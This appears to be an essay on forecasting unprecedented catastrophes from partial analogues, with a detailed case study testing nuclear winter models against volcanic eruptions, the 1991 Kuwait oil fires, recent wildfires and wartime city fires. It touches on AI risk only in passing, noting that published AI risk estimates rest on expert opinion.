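# Estimating unprecedented catastrophes from partial analogues, and what the method can say about AI risk

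## What a partial analogue is and how it enters a forecast

Most risk analysis starts from records of past events. Insurers use records of house fires to set premiums, and engineers use records of floods to size spillways. Anyone estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count. Smoke from burning cities has never blocked enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter, no pandemic has killed most of humanity, and no AI system has taken lasting control away from people. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, notes in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the most severe global catastrophes have never happened, so they cannot be quantified from past event data alone.

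Forecasters therefore use *partial analogues*, which are observed events that share some, but not all, of the causes or effects of a catastrophe that has not happened. A volcanic eruption that dims the sun is a partial analogue of nuclear winter because both darken the sky, though the eruption lacks the war and the soot. How much weight to give an analogue is partly a matter of judgement. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that human extinction has no relative frequency, and that relating it to natural extinctions, super-eruptions or nuclear near misses always involves some subjectivity.

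A forecaster can estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case by assigning the case to a *reference class*, a set of past cases, and using the *base rate*, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. But one event fits many classes, and their base rates can differ. For example, the estimated chance that a 50-year-old Englishman reaches 61 changes once the forecaster learns that he has tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this ambiguity in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) opens its discussion of reference classes with his passage, but denies that the ambiguity is a genuine problem for the theory of probability. It is still a practical problem for forecasters, because the choice of class can determine the answer before any calculation starts, and researchers dispute whether advanced AI has a usable class at all.

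*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. In well-calibrated forecasts, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and a one-off catastrophe provides at most one. Even a century without the catastrophe would barely help distinguish an annual risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, since the chance of such a century is about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second.

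Forecasters can check such a method only indirectly. A method that gives a probability for the catastrophe often gives probabilities for lesser disasters too, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recommends comparing those with the observed record. Forecasters can also test component steps separately when these are common enough to count, as laboratory infections are. Or they can make a forecast using only the data available at some past date and compare it with what followed.

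None of these checks tests the forecast of the catastrophe itself. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that good calibration overall does not, in general, guarantee good calibration for extremes, so a forecaster may do well on ordinary wet days for years and still be badly wrong about the worst storm. The paper also extends an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule, the standard tool for grading probabilistic forecasts, can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail.

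### Event rate and event size

Many estimates built on analogues rest on one piece of arithmetic:

annual probability of catastrophe ≈ (events per year) × (chance that an event exceeds size *s*)

Here *s* is the size at which an event counts as the catastrophe, and the approximation holds when the product is small. Allen and colleagues call the two parts occurrence and severity, and show that a forecast can be right about either one and wrong about the other.

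Suppose fifty years of records contain ten events, none larger than *s*. The rate is about 0.2 events a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. The records barely constrain the chance that an event exceeds *s*, ruling out only values above about 26% at the same confidence level. One analyst may fit a curve and estimate this chance at one in 100, and another may estimate it at one in 10,000. Both estimates are consistent with the records, but they imply annual risks of one in 500 and one in 50,000.

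Volcanoes show the same imbalance in real data. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) estimated that eruptions of at least 300 million tonnes occur 0.22 times a year, with a 95% range of 0.18 to 0.26. They estimated that super-eruptions, which eject at least a trillion tonnes, occur every 17,000 years on average, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000. The top of the first range is 1.4 times the bottom, compared with nine times for the second. Even the second range may understate the uncertainty, since Mason and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the average wait was 45,000 to 714,000 years.

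Most of the uncertainty is usually about severity. But when the triggering event also has no precedent, the first factor, its probability, can be just as uncertain. Rowe and Beard quote a 90% interval of 0.001% to 7% a year for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The threshold *s* is uncertain too, because nobody knows how many deaths civilisation could suffer and still recover.

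### Four uses of an analogue

An analogue can test a mechanism. A *natural experiment* is an event that tests a model's prediction even though nobody arranged it for research. For example, a huge wildfire can test whether smoke rises as a nuclear winter model implies. The result changes how much one should trust the model, but it can't be used to estimate how often nuclear war occurs.

A second use is *tail extrapolation*, which means fitting a curve to the largest observed events and using it to estimate the chance of one larger than any observed. Researchers have done this for solar flares and for deaths from bioterrorism. It produces a numerical probability, but it assumes that small and giant events lie on the same curve.

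A different kind of inference, the *survival bound*, uses a long period without a catastrophe to set an upper limit on its risk. Physicists have argued this way about particle colliders. Cosmic rays, many with energies well above those of any human experiment, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The inference does not show how far below the upper limit the true risk lies.

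Finally, an analogue can supply one step of a scenario. Researchers have estimated the chance that work on enhanced influenza viruses starts a pandemic by multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that containment then fails. *Near misses*, in which some steps towards a catastrophe occurred and the rest did not, are also analogues of this kind. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, illustrate their value by supposing that the annual chance of an asteroid strike is 0.004. A century of records would then have about a two-in-three chance of containing no strikes, in which case an analyst who counted only strikes would underestimate the risk. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would correct the estimate.

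### Five checks on the borrowing

Whichever use a forecaster has in mind, five properties of the analogue decide how much weight it can bear.

The first is **shared mechanism**, which flood engineers routinely take into account. On the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of the United States, some floods come from intense tropical storms and others from general cyclonic storms, and frequency can fall with flood size at very different rates for the two kinds. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019), a US manual for dam and levee safety, warns against pooling them and tells analysts to fit a separate curve to each before combining the two.

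An analogue can also differ from the forecast event in **scale**. A single site typically has 50 to 100 years of flood records, but risk assessment for a high-hazard dam needs estimates of floods with an annual probability below 1 in 10,000. In one example in the manual, gauge readings, historical accounts and geological traces of ancient floods together support the curve to an annual probability of about 1 in 1,000. Estimates for rarer floods depend entirely on the fitted distribution. The US Geological Survey likewise warns, in *Flood-frequency estimation for very low annual exceedance probabilities* (2020), of large uncertainties when analysts extrapolate site records beyond 1 in 1,000.

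Cyber insurance shows how fast uncertainty grows as forecasts move beyond the largest recorded event. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, fitted a curve to more than 150 multi-victim incidents found in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, then refitted it to 10,000 resampled versions of the data (the kittens are events that cost under $1 billion). For an event the size of the largest in the set, the MOVEit breach of 2023, the estimated wait averaged 4.2 years, with a standard deviation of 2.9. At 100 times that size it averaged 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621, and at 1,000 times, 906 years, with a standard deviation of 4,486. These spreads leave out uncertainty about the curve's shape. Two other shapes fitted the claims about as well, and both make giant events rarer.

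**Stationarity** is the assumption that the process producing events does not change over time. It became a problem for Henderson and colleagues when they compared their curve with history. The curve implies an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but a separate catalogue of cyber catastrophes lists nine in the 28 years to 2026. They still call the fit plausible, because 82% of the catalogue's losses fell between 1998 and 2004 and a slightly higher baseline loss leaves only one such event since 2005. But if the early years were different, a curve fitted to five recent years cannot show that those conditions won't return. Some changes can also raise the risk while others lower it. Beard and colleagues cite one researcher who stresses that laboratory safety standards have risen, and another who argues that because of air travel, dense cities and factory farms, past epidemics understate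 the current danger.

A fourth check is whether the **record is complete**. Rougier and colleagues began with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years and plotted the cumulative count for each size. Recorded eruptions become sparser further back in time, far more so for small eruptions than for large ones, which suggests that evidence has been lost, not that eruptions used to be less frequent. So for each size class they kept only the period for which the record looked complete, which for most classes was within the last 2,000 years. They had only four eruptions in the class that contains super-eruptions, about a third of the number expected from the rest of the curve, and they suspect that around eight more are undiscovered. Missing large events make the danger look too small, while missing small ones make too large a share of events look catastrophic.

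The last check is **similarity of human response**, because people's reactions to a disaster change its outcome. According to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, the scale of public reaction set COVID-19 apart from earlier epidemics, yet models built for those epidemics rarely include such a reaction. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* compares the features and accuracy of models that forecast American COVID-19 deaths, and finds that accuracy improved most when models captured how transmission changed as people responded to the risk. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* reports that standard models without behaviour change also misestimate how transmissible a disease is and how many people it finally infects. Human response often makes a disaster smaller, but in a war it may take the form of retaliation and make the disaster larger.

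### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate can pass all five checks and still rest on a mistake. Ord and colleagues start from the observation that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flawed argument would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk, and the overall probability is just over one in a million.

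A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an overly pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Expertise and high stakes offer limited protection against errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.

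Their main case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some physicists had asked whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. An influential safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Their repaired argument gave a limit below one in a trillion a year, which shows that a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean the danger is larger.

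The weak point in the formula is P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest term to estimate, and in the worked example they simply suppose a value of one in 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million reduces the total to about two in a billion, only double the original report's figure. The formula still supports a more modest conclusion, that nobody should quote one in a billion without some reason to think P(X | ¬A) is tiny too. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because both arguments would have to fail.

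The correction also raises the estimate only when the calculated risk is extremely small. At 10%, a small error term makes little difference, and a serious flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Estimates of AI risk of several percent could therefore be too high or too low.

### What published estimates rest on

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroid strikes to AI, and examined how each estimate was reached. In 45% of the sources, the estimate rested at least partly on subjective opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. This was true of every source on AI.

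The reviewers also graded ten families of method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and practical usefulness. Simple "toy" models and extrapolation from past events scored Low on everything except accessibility. Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, scored Very Low on accessibility and High on everything else. These grades are informal judgements. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), a reply to a critic, the reviewers accepted his view that rigour and accessibility trade off against each other.

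Two groups used the same toy model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research. Their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude because they interpreted the historical record differently and so chose different inputs.

For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended replacing loose surveys with structured elicitation, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. A common refinement is to give more weight to experts with better track records, but this is hard to apply because no expert has a record of predicting unprecedented events. Their records on short-term AI milestones could be used instead, but Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to establish how skill at predicting those milestones relates to skill at predicting the long term.

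## Volcanic eruptions, oil fires and wildfires as tests of nuclear winter models

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the planet and ruin harvests for years. Researchers first modelled it in the early 1980s. Nobody can test the whole hypothesis by experiment, but it is a chain of physical claims, and natural events have tested several of them one at a time. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress requested, covers this chain from the bombs to the food supply.

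Nuclear explosions ignite a city's fuel, such as timber, plastics and oil. Separate fires may then merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a single column of hot gas. Some of the fuel turns into soot, black carbon particles that absorb sunlight. Soot that rises higher has a longer effect. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, particles that take up water last about a week before rain or settling removes them. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and up to 20 km at the equator, is so dry that particles can stay for years. Soot there blocks sunlight, which cools the surface and harms crops.

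The first half of the chain is a multiplication:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit area × share of fuel burned × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

The second half turns that mass into darkness, cooling and lost food. No natural event covers the whole chain.

| Link | Events that test it | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and fire | City fires of the Second World War | Modern buildings and city layouts |
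| Soot produced | Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Burning buildings |
| Injection height | Kuwait; wildfires in British Columbia (2017) and Australia (2019–20) | Urban fuel |
| Lifetime in the stratosphere | Volcanoes; the same wildfires | Soot in large amounts |
| Cooling | Pinatubo, 1991 | Soot, and many years of dimming |
| Crop loss | Tambora, 1815; El Chichón, 1982; Pinatubo | Deep cooling worldwide |

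### Pinatubo and the forecast of 1991

Cooling is the best-tested link. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed droplets of sulphuric acid, or sulphate aerosol. These droplets reflect sunlight, so the surface should cool. James Hansen's group at NASA set out to predict the amount of cooling before it happened.

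In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) assumed that the aerosol's optical depth, a measure of how much light a layer blocks, was nearly twice that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. Their climate model then forecast a temperature drop of about half a degree Celsius, with strong cooling from late 1991 that would peak in late 1992. They also expected the cooling to outweigh the warming from a developing El Niño by mid-1992, and record warmth to return later in the decade. When the temperature reports for 1992 came in, the journal *Science* judged the forecast correct in *Pinatubo global cooling on target*.

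Parker, Wilson and colleagues (1996) found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that the surface was up to 0.5°C cooler for several months around mid-1992, and the troposphere up to 0.6°C cooler. This roughly agreed with the models, except in the northern winters of 1991–92 and 1992–93, when shifts in atmospheric circulation warmed the continents more than modelled.

In *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 1996), Hansen's group examined its own errors. The model had simulated somewhat too much surface cooling. In the stratosphere, where the aerosol absorbs some heat, the real warming lasted much longer than the simulated warming. The group traced this second error to particle size, for which El Chichón was an imperfect analogue. Based on one set of measurements after that eruption, the group had assumed that the droplets would shrink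 within six months, but Pinatubo's kept growing for about a year.

Pinatubo was also an easier test for the models than the longer record. Hansen, Sato and colleagues averaged the five eruptions since about 1880 that dimmed the sun most and found a peak cooling of 0.25°C, give or take 0.1°C, while climate models of the time typically gave about 0.5°C. They also warn that the measured cooling changes by 0.05 to 0.1°C depending on the baseline period. The Pinatubo forecast got the sign, timing and rough size of the cooling right, which is a real success for a model with 1980s physics and only one or two layers for the stratosphere, but it does not show that such models were accurate to a tenth of a degree.

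The test was also narrow because Hansen's group could use observations from the three months after Pinatubo erupted, so they did not have to predict how much aerosol an eruption makes or how high it travels. Anyone forecasting a nuclear winter has to calculate the smoke from assumptions about targets, fuel and fire. Pinatubo supports the step from a known aerosol layer in the stratosphere to cooling at the ground, but it does not test the earlier steps.

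### How soot differs from sulphate

Volcanic eruptions are a poor guide to how long soot from a nuclear war would stay in the atmosphere, because sulphate mostly reflects sunlight whereas soot absorbs it. Soot heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot higher, a process called *self-lofting*. Sulphate from recent tropical eruptions has an e-folding time (the time taken to fall to 37% of the starting amount) of about two years. At that rate, a sulphate cloud takes about 4.6 years to shrink tenfold. Soot that lofts itself higher should last longer, and simulations of a large nuclear war show climate effects for more than a decade.

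Heating the stratosphere also speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Pinatubo warmed the stratosphere by a few degrees, but in some simulations that the National Academies committee reviewed, even a regional nuclear war heats parts of it by up to 80°C. Volcanoes destroy ozone too, but largely through chemistry on the surface of the droplets.

A volcanic cloud is also a short pulse, and the planet responds differently to a pulse than to years of dimming. A very simple energy-balance model shows why:

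C dT/dt = F − λT

Here *T* is the change in temperature and *F* the change in the energy that the planet absorbs. *C* is the heat capacity of the surface, mostly the ocean, and λ measures how strongly a change in temperature alters the heat lost to space. If *F* switches on and stays constant, then

T = (F/λ)(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where τ = C/λ

If τ is five years, one year of dimming produces only 18% of the eventual cooling, while ten years produce 86%. For a short pulse, the formula reduces to roughly T = Ft/C, which does not depend on λ. Pinatubo was therefore mainly a test of F and C. Hansen, Sato and colleagues similarly observe that the short-term response to volcanic aerosol depends only weakly on a model's long-run climate sensitivity. Sensitivity would matter more in a nuclear winter lasting a decade.

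### Why a hundred Pinatubos would not cool a hundred times as much

Larger eruptions are an obvious source of evidence about a thicker veil. Toba, in Indonesia, erupted about 74,000 years ago and put an estimated 10 to 360 times as much sulphur into the stratosphere as Pinatubo. In climate models, an eruption with 100 times Pinatubo's sulphur causes much less than 100 times its cooling of about 0.4°C, which would be 40°C. Two early simulations of an eruption this size still produced about 10°C of cooling, and both assumed droplets the same size as Pinatubo's.

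Timmreck, Graf and colleagues (2010), in *Aerosol size confines climate response to volcanic super-eruptions*, simulated the chemistry, collisions and growth of particles after an injection of 850 million tonnes of sulphur, 100 times their figure for Pinatubo. They then used the resulting cloud to drive a model of the atmosphere and ocean, which they ran five times from different starting conditions. Peak global cooling averaged 3.5°C across the runs, ranging from 3.1 to 3.8°C depending on the state of the tropical Pacific. A year after the eruption, some continental regions had cooled by as much as 12°C.

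In a dense cloud, droplets collide more often and merge into larger ones. A tonne of large droplets has less surface area than a tonne of small ones, so it reflects less sunlight. Large droplets also trap more of the heat rising from the ground, and they fall faster, so the simulated cloud had thinned to background levels by the fourth year. At its peak, the cloud cut incoming solar energy by 63 watts per square metre but trapped 45 watts of heat, for a net loss of 18. One of the earlier simulations, with Pinatubo-sized droplets, had a net loss of 60.

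Droplet growth can limit how much more light extra sulphur blocks. If droplet radius grows as the injected mass to the power *k*, the total area that blocks light grows as mass to the power 1 − *k*. If extra sulphur only makes more droplets, *k* is 0 and 100 times the sulphur gives 100 times the area. If it only enlarges the same number of droplets, *k* is 1/3 and the area grows about 22-fold, before counting the heat that larger droplets trap and their faster fallout.

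Nobody knows the true value of *k*, since no eruption with more sulphur than Pinatubo has been measured with modern instruments. *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement between published models to this uncertainty. For similar amounts of sulphur, those models predict anywhere from 2°C to more than 8°C of cooling. When McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues varied droplet size in their own simulations for the paper, the results ranged from extreme cooling to widespread warming. They combined these results with tree-ring temperatures from the years after a large eruption in 1257 and concluded that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5°C, however much sulphur reaches the stratosphere. This conclusion goes well beyond what Timmreck and colleagues found, and it depends on one group's models and on tree-ring records that disagree about the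 size of the cooling.

The weaker claim, that cooling increases far less than in proportion to sulphate, has better support. The same medieval eruption, which earlier studies dated to 1258, left about ten times as much sulphate in the stratosphere as Pinatubo. Yet Timmreck, Lorenz and colleagues (2009) note in *Limited temperature response to the very large AD 1258 volcanic eruption* that it did not cool the surface substantially more than Pinatubo did. Archaeologists have also found signs of continuous human settlement in northern India and South Africa through the Toba eruption.

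A forecaster who extrapolated from Pinatubo to much larger eruptions would have gone wrong even with perfect data on small ones, because the process changes with scale. But the limit on cooling from sulphate does not simply carry over to soot. Sulphate cooling is limited because the droplets merge, reflect less light and fall, whereas soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises.

### From dimmer sunlight to lost crops

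The classic case of crop loss after an eruption is Tambora, an Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1815. In 1816, the "year without a summer", killing frosts struck the north-eastern United States in June, July and August, and crops failed widely in Europe and India. Yet records from about 50 weather stations in the Northern Hemisphere suggest a mean cooling of only about 0.5°C, not much more than their ordinary year-to-year variation. Some regions barely cooled, and others warmed. Frosts can evidently destroy harvests even when average cooling is small, so any simple conversion from global temperature to food production is suspect. The small average and the regional differences are also reasons not to blame the volcano for every bad harvest of 1816.

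Modern eruptions allow a cleaner test. To assess proposals to cool the planet by adding sulphate to the stratosphere, Proctor, Hsiang and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating global agricultural effects of geoengineering using volcanic eruptions*, used El Chichón and Pinatubo to estimate how a sulphate veil affects crop yields through sunlight alone. The change in sunlight reduced yields of maize, soy, rice and wheat. They projected that in the middle of this century, the harm to crops from scattered sunlight would roughly cancel the benefit of a cooler climate.

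In a nuclear winter, cooling would add to the crop damage from dimming instead of offsetting it. Cooling relieves crops of heat stress in a warming world, but a deep and sudden chill would shorten or eliminate the growing season. The study gives evidence that dimming by itself harms major crops, though only at the levels caused by volcanic eruptions. The National Academies committee lists the effect of abrupt cooling on yields as a major research gap, and warns against predicting how ecosystems would respond by reversing the results of gradual warming studies.

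### Kuwait: a forecast from the wrong analogue

Oil fires tested an earlier part of the chain. Iraq had threatened to burn all 363 of Kuwait's productive oil wells. In January 1991, during the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in *A Weapon Beyond Control*, published in the Los Angeles Times, that the smoke could endanger the food supply of hundreds of millions of people in South Asia. Sagan had co-authored one of the first nuclear winter studies.

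He argued that soot would enter the air at one rate and leave it at another, so that a steady pall would build up. The higher the soot lofted itself, the farther east it would drift before falling or raining out. The pall might cover South Asia, or even 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. He offered Tambora as a real-world example. He acknowledged that the volcano had injected far more material, to a greater height, and that its particles were transparent. But his group had calculated that about as much sunlight would get through the Kuwaiti pall as had got through Tambora's cloud, and he described the failed harvests and food riots of 1816.

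Other modellers disagreed at the time. The UK Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected little effect on global temperature, though the smoke might cool the surface locally. Michael MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day at Los Angeles airport. *Science* reported both forecasts in *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* (1991).

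Iraqi forces carried out the threat in February. They damaged or destroyed 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries and set 610 of them alight, so a lack of fires does not explain why Sagan's forecast failed. In *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, Browning, Allam and Ballard (1991) used satellite observations of the plume to calculate that most of the smoke would stay in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere. They estimated that daytime temperatures would drop by about 10°C within 200 km of the fires, but thought any change in the Asian monsoon was unlikely to exceed its natural variation.

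Two research aircraft then measured the smoke between 16 May and 12 June. Hobbs and Radke (1992), in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, never found it above about 6 km, even where it had travelled 1,600 km in 48 hours. That is well below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 km in that region. The fires emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, a twentieth of what some worst-case forecasts had assumed. The smoke was also less black than expected, and its particles formed cloud droplets so readily that they probably lasted only days.

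The smoke was severe locally. The thickest parts of the plume let through about 10% of the sunlight, and Bahrain, some 400 km away, had its coldest May in 35 years. MacCracken's comparison to an airport was reasonable for air quality at a distance. At 160 km downwind of Kuwait City, the plume held about 210 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, compared with a US daily limit of 150 for all particles. The comparison doesn't convey how dark it was under the plume. But the Met Office and Livermore were right about the global effect, which was the point in dispute.

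Sagan's reasoning went wrong in more than one step. The steady amount of smoke in the air equals the emission rate multiplied by the average time aloft, so errors in the two multiply. A forecast 20 times too high for soot emissions and ten times too high for time aloft would overstate the amount of smoke 200-fold. The height the smoke reached was decisive because it controls how long smoke stays aloft, and the fires were not intense enough to push smoke through the layers of stable air over the region.

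Self-lofting did occur, but the smoke rose too slowly to reach the upper troposphere before wind shear and mixing dispersed it. Herring (1994) calculated in *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke* that sunlight could heat the plume at rates of up to 90°C a day. But the warm smoke covered such a wide area that it could rise only gradually as a body.

The comparison failed the shared-mechanism check for an analogue. Sagan compared Tambora with the Kuwait fires because both dimmed sunlight, but they differed in what made the dimming last. Tambora's haze was in the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. Sagan mentioned the difference in altitude but argued as if it did not matter much.

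### Whether Kuwait counts against nuclear winter

The oil fires did not test what soot does in the stratosphere, because none of their smoke got there. The failed forecast is therefore poor evidence against nuclear winter itself, although Sagan had helped to develop both. The burning wells were scattered across a desert, and their smoke stayed low because the fires were only modestly intense and the air was stable. Those conditions need not apply to a firestorm in a city. Hobbs and Radke themselves agreed with Sagan that in parts of the Gulf the smoke had produced a small-scale imitation of nuclear winter.

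The reply is sound, but the Kuwait oil fires did test one number in the models. Nuclear winter calculations from 1990 assumed that 3% to 10% of burning petroleum turns into soot, with an average of 6%. Hobbs and Radke measured only 0.3% to 0.6% in the merged plumes. They thought burning pools of oil were a better match for a war, and two of those gave 1.6% and 2.8%. Petroleum supplied about 34% of all the soot in the predictions, so replacing 6% with the average for the two pools would cut total soot by about 22%. The correction is worth making, but even the merged-plume figure would cut total soot by only 31%.

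If the Kuwait oil fires don't count as a test because they were too weak, then nuclear winter requires cities to burn much more fiercely, and those who make this argument need evidence that cities would.

### Smoke that did reach the stratosphere

In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia provided the test that the Kuwait oil fires had not. Their heat created thunderstorms, called pyrocumulonimbus clouds, that carried smoke to about 12 km. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume* (Yu, Toon and colleagues, 2019) used satellite data to track the smoke, which rose to 23 km within two months and remained detectable for more than eight months. The researchers reproduced the rise in a climate model with about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke, 2% of it soot.

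Observations had now shown that smoke can loft itself in the stratosphere, which strengthens an assumption that nuclear winter models depend on. But the same plume's lifetime was 40% shorter than a standard model predicted, and the team could match the decay by letting ozone destroy the organic material that made up most of the smoke.

The merged Kuwaiti plume was 15% to 20% soot by mass, far more than the Canadian smoke, but it stayed below 6 km while the Canadian smoke climbed 11 km. Soot content alone evidently does not determine how high smoke rises. Starting height also matters, because smoke near the stratosphere has time to heat up and rise, whereas lower smoke encounters rain and wind shear first.

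The Australian fires of 2019–20 provided a similar test on a larger scale. Their smoke rose from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, and some of it reached 35 km. Estimates of the mass of smoke that entered the stratosphere range from 0.4 to 2.1 million tonnes. One model-based estimate is 0.9 million tonnes, of which about 2.5% was soot.

How far these events fall short of a nuclear war depends on whether one counts all the smoke or only the soot. Simulations of a large war often put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, which is 500 times the total smoke from the 2017 Canadian fires. Only about 6,000 tonnes of that smoke was soot, so the ratio for soot alone is 25,000. For the Australian fires, using the estimate of 0.9 million tonnes of smoke, the ratios are about 170 for total smoke and 7,000 for soot.

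The larger ratio is the better guide to darkness and self-lofting, because soot accounts for most of the sunlight that smoke absorbs. The smaller ratio compares all of a wildfire's smoke with only the soot from a war, which is fair only if the war's smoke is pure soot, as some simulations assume. But if war smoke were 20% soot, about the top of the range in Kuwait's merged plume, 150 million tonnes of soot would come with 600 million tonnes of other material, and the total-smoke ratio for 2017 would rise from 500 to 2,500. The National Academies committee regards the soot share as a key unknown, since pure soot would rise much faster and higher than the mixtures seen in wildfires.

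Over a gap this wide, the processes may change, as they do for sulphate. In denser smoke, particles would collide and clump more often, and smoke at the top of a thick layer would shade the smoke below, which would heat up less. The wildfires show that self-lofting happens, but they cannot show that it works the same way with thousands of times more soot.

Wildfires also give a rough figure for the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee divided estimates of the Australian smoke in the stratosphere, 1.1 million tonnes on average, by estimates of the smoke the fires produced, 7.5 million tonnes. After allowing for the errors in both, it got a mean share of 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points. Dividing the two central figures directly gives only 15%. The mean is higher because the committee drew random values from the error ranges, and draws with very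 little smoke at the ground produced very large shares. A modeller could defend any share from a few per cent to about half.

### City fires and the uncertainty that builds up

The evidence is weakest for the start of the chain. The Hamburg firestorm of July 1943, started by incendiary bombs, sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 km, around the height where the stratosphere can begin at that latitude. The height that smoke reached over Hiroshima is uncertain. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities to have been attacked with nuclear weapons, and the fire in Nagasaki burned only about a quarter of the area that burned in Hiroshima, perhaps because there was less fuel, because firebreaks stopped it or because hills shielded buildings from the heat.

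The National Academies committee warns that old city fires may be "poor analogs" for modern ones, because building materials, city layouts and fire safety standards have all changed. Nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do after a nuclear strike. It isn't obvious whether these differences raise or lower the estimate, so a modeller cannot correct for them by scaling the old fires up or down.

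In one set of simulations that the committee cites, fires that sent smoke only 2 to 4 km up had a negligible effect on climate, while more intense fires had progressively larger effects. Published studies of the same nuclear exchange reach different conclusions about its climate effects mainly because their estimates of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere differ.

The committee did no modelling and did not estimate how likely a nuclear winter is. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, noting that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands. It judged knowledge of climate dynamics to be "relatively robust", in the National Academies' words, but found that much less is understood about how states would use the weapons, how fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. The natural experiments have mostly tested climate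 dynamics, the part of the chain that scientists already understood best.

The committee also stresses that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Suppose each of the five factors in the soot calculation could be wrong by a factor of two. The total would be wrong by a factor of 32 if every error were in the same direction, and typically by a factor of about 4.7 if the errors were independent. To estimate an annual risk, a forecaster would then have to multiply by the annual probability of the war, which is at least as hard to estimate.

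Some effects saturate, however, so adding smoke eventually makes little further difference. A smoke layer of optical depth *d* blocks a share of direct sunlight equal to 1 − e^(−d), which is 63% at a depth of 1, 86% at 2 and 98% at 4. Results from studies of very large wars therefore cannot be scaled down in proportion, since a war with half the smoke may bring nearly the same darkness at its peak.

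Saturation also makes uncertainty about the smoke matter less for peak darkness in larger wars. If a war's best-estimate optical depth is 1, the typical error of a factor of 4.7 means the smoke might block anywhere from 19% to 99% of direct sunlight, a range that runs from a bad year to a catastrophe. If the best estimate is 10, the range is only 88% to almost 100%. So the committee's rule that uncertainty grows at every step need not hold for peak darkness in a very large war, though it does hold for smaller ones. The amount of soot still affects how long the darkness lasts, since each doubling adds about 70% of an e-folding time before the sky clears to a given level.

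## Extrapolating from the sizes of past wars, attacks and earthquakes

Some researchers estimate how likely a very large war is from the sizes of past wars. Small wars are common and large ones are rare. If frequency falls with size along a regular curve, researchers can extend that curve beyond the largest past wars, a method called tail extrapolation. They have also applied it to terrorist attacks, earthquakes, epidemics and AI failures.

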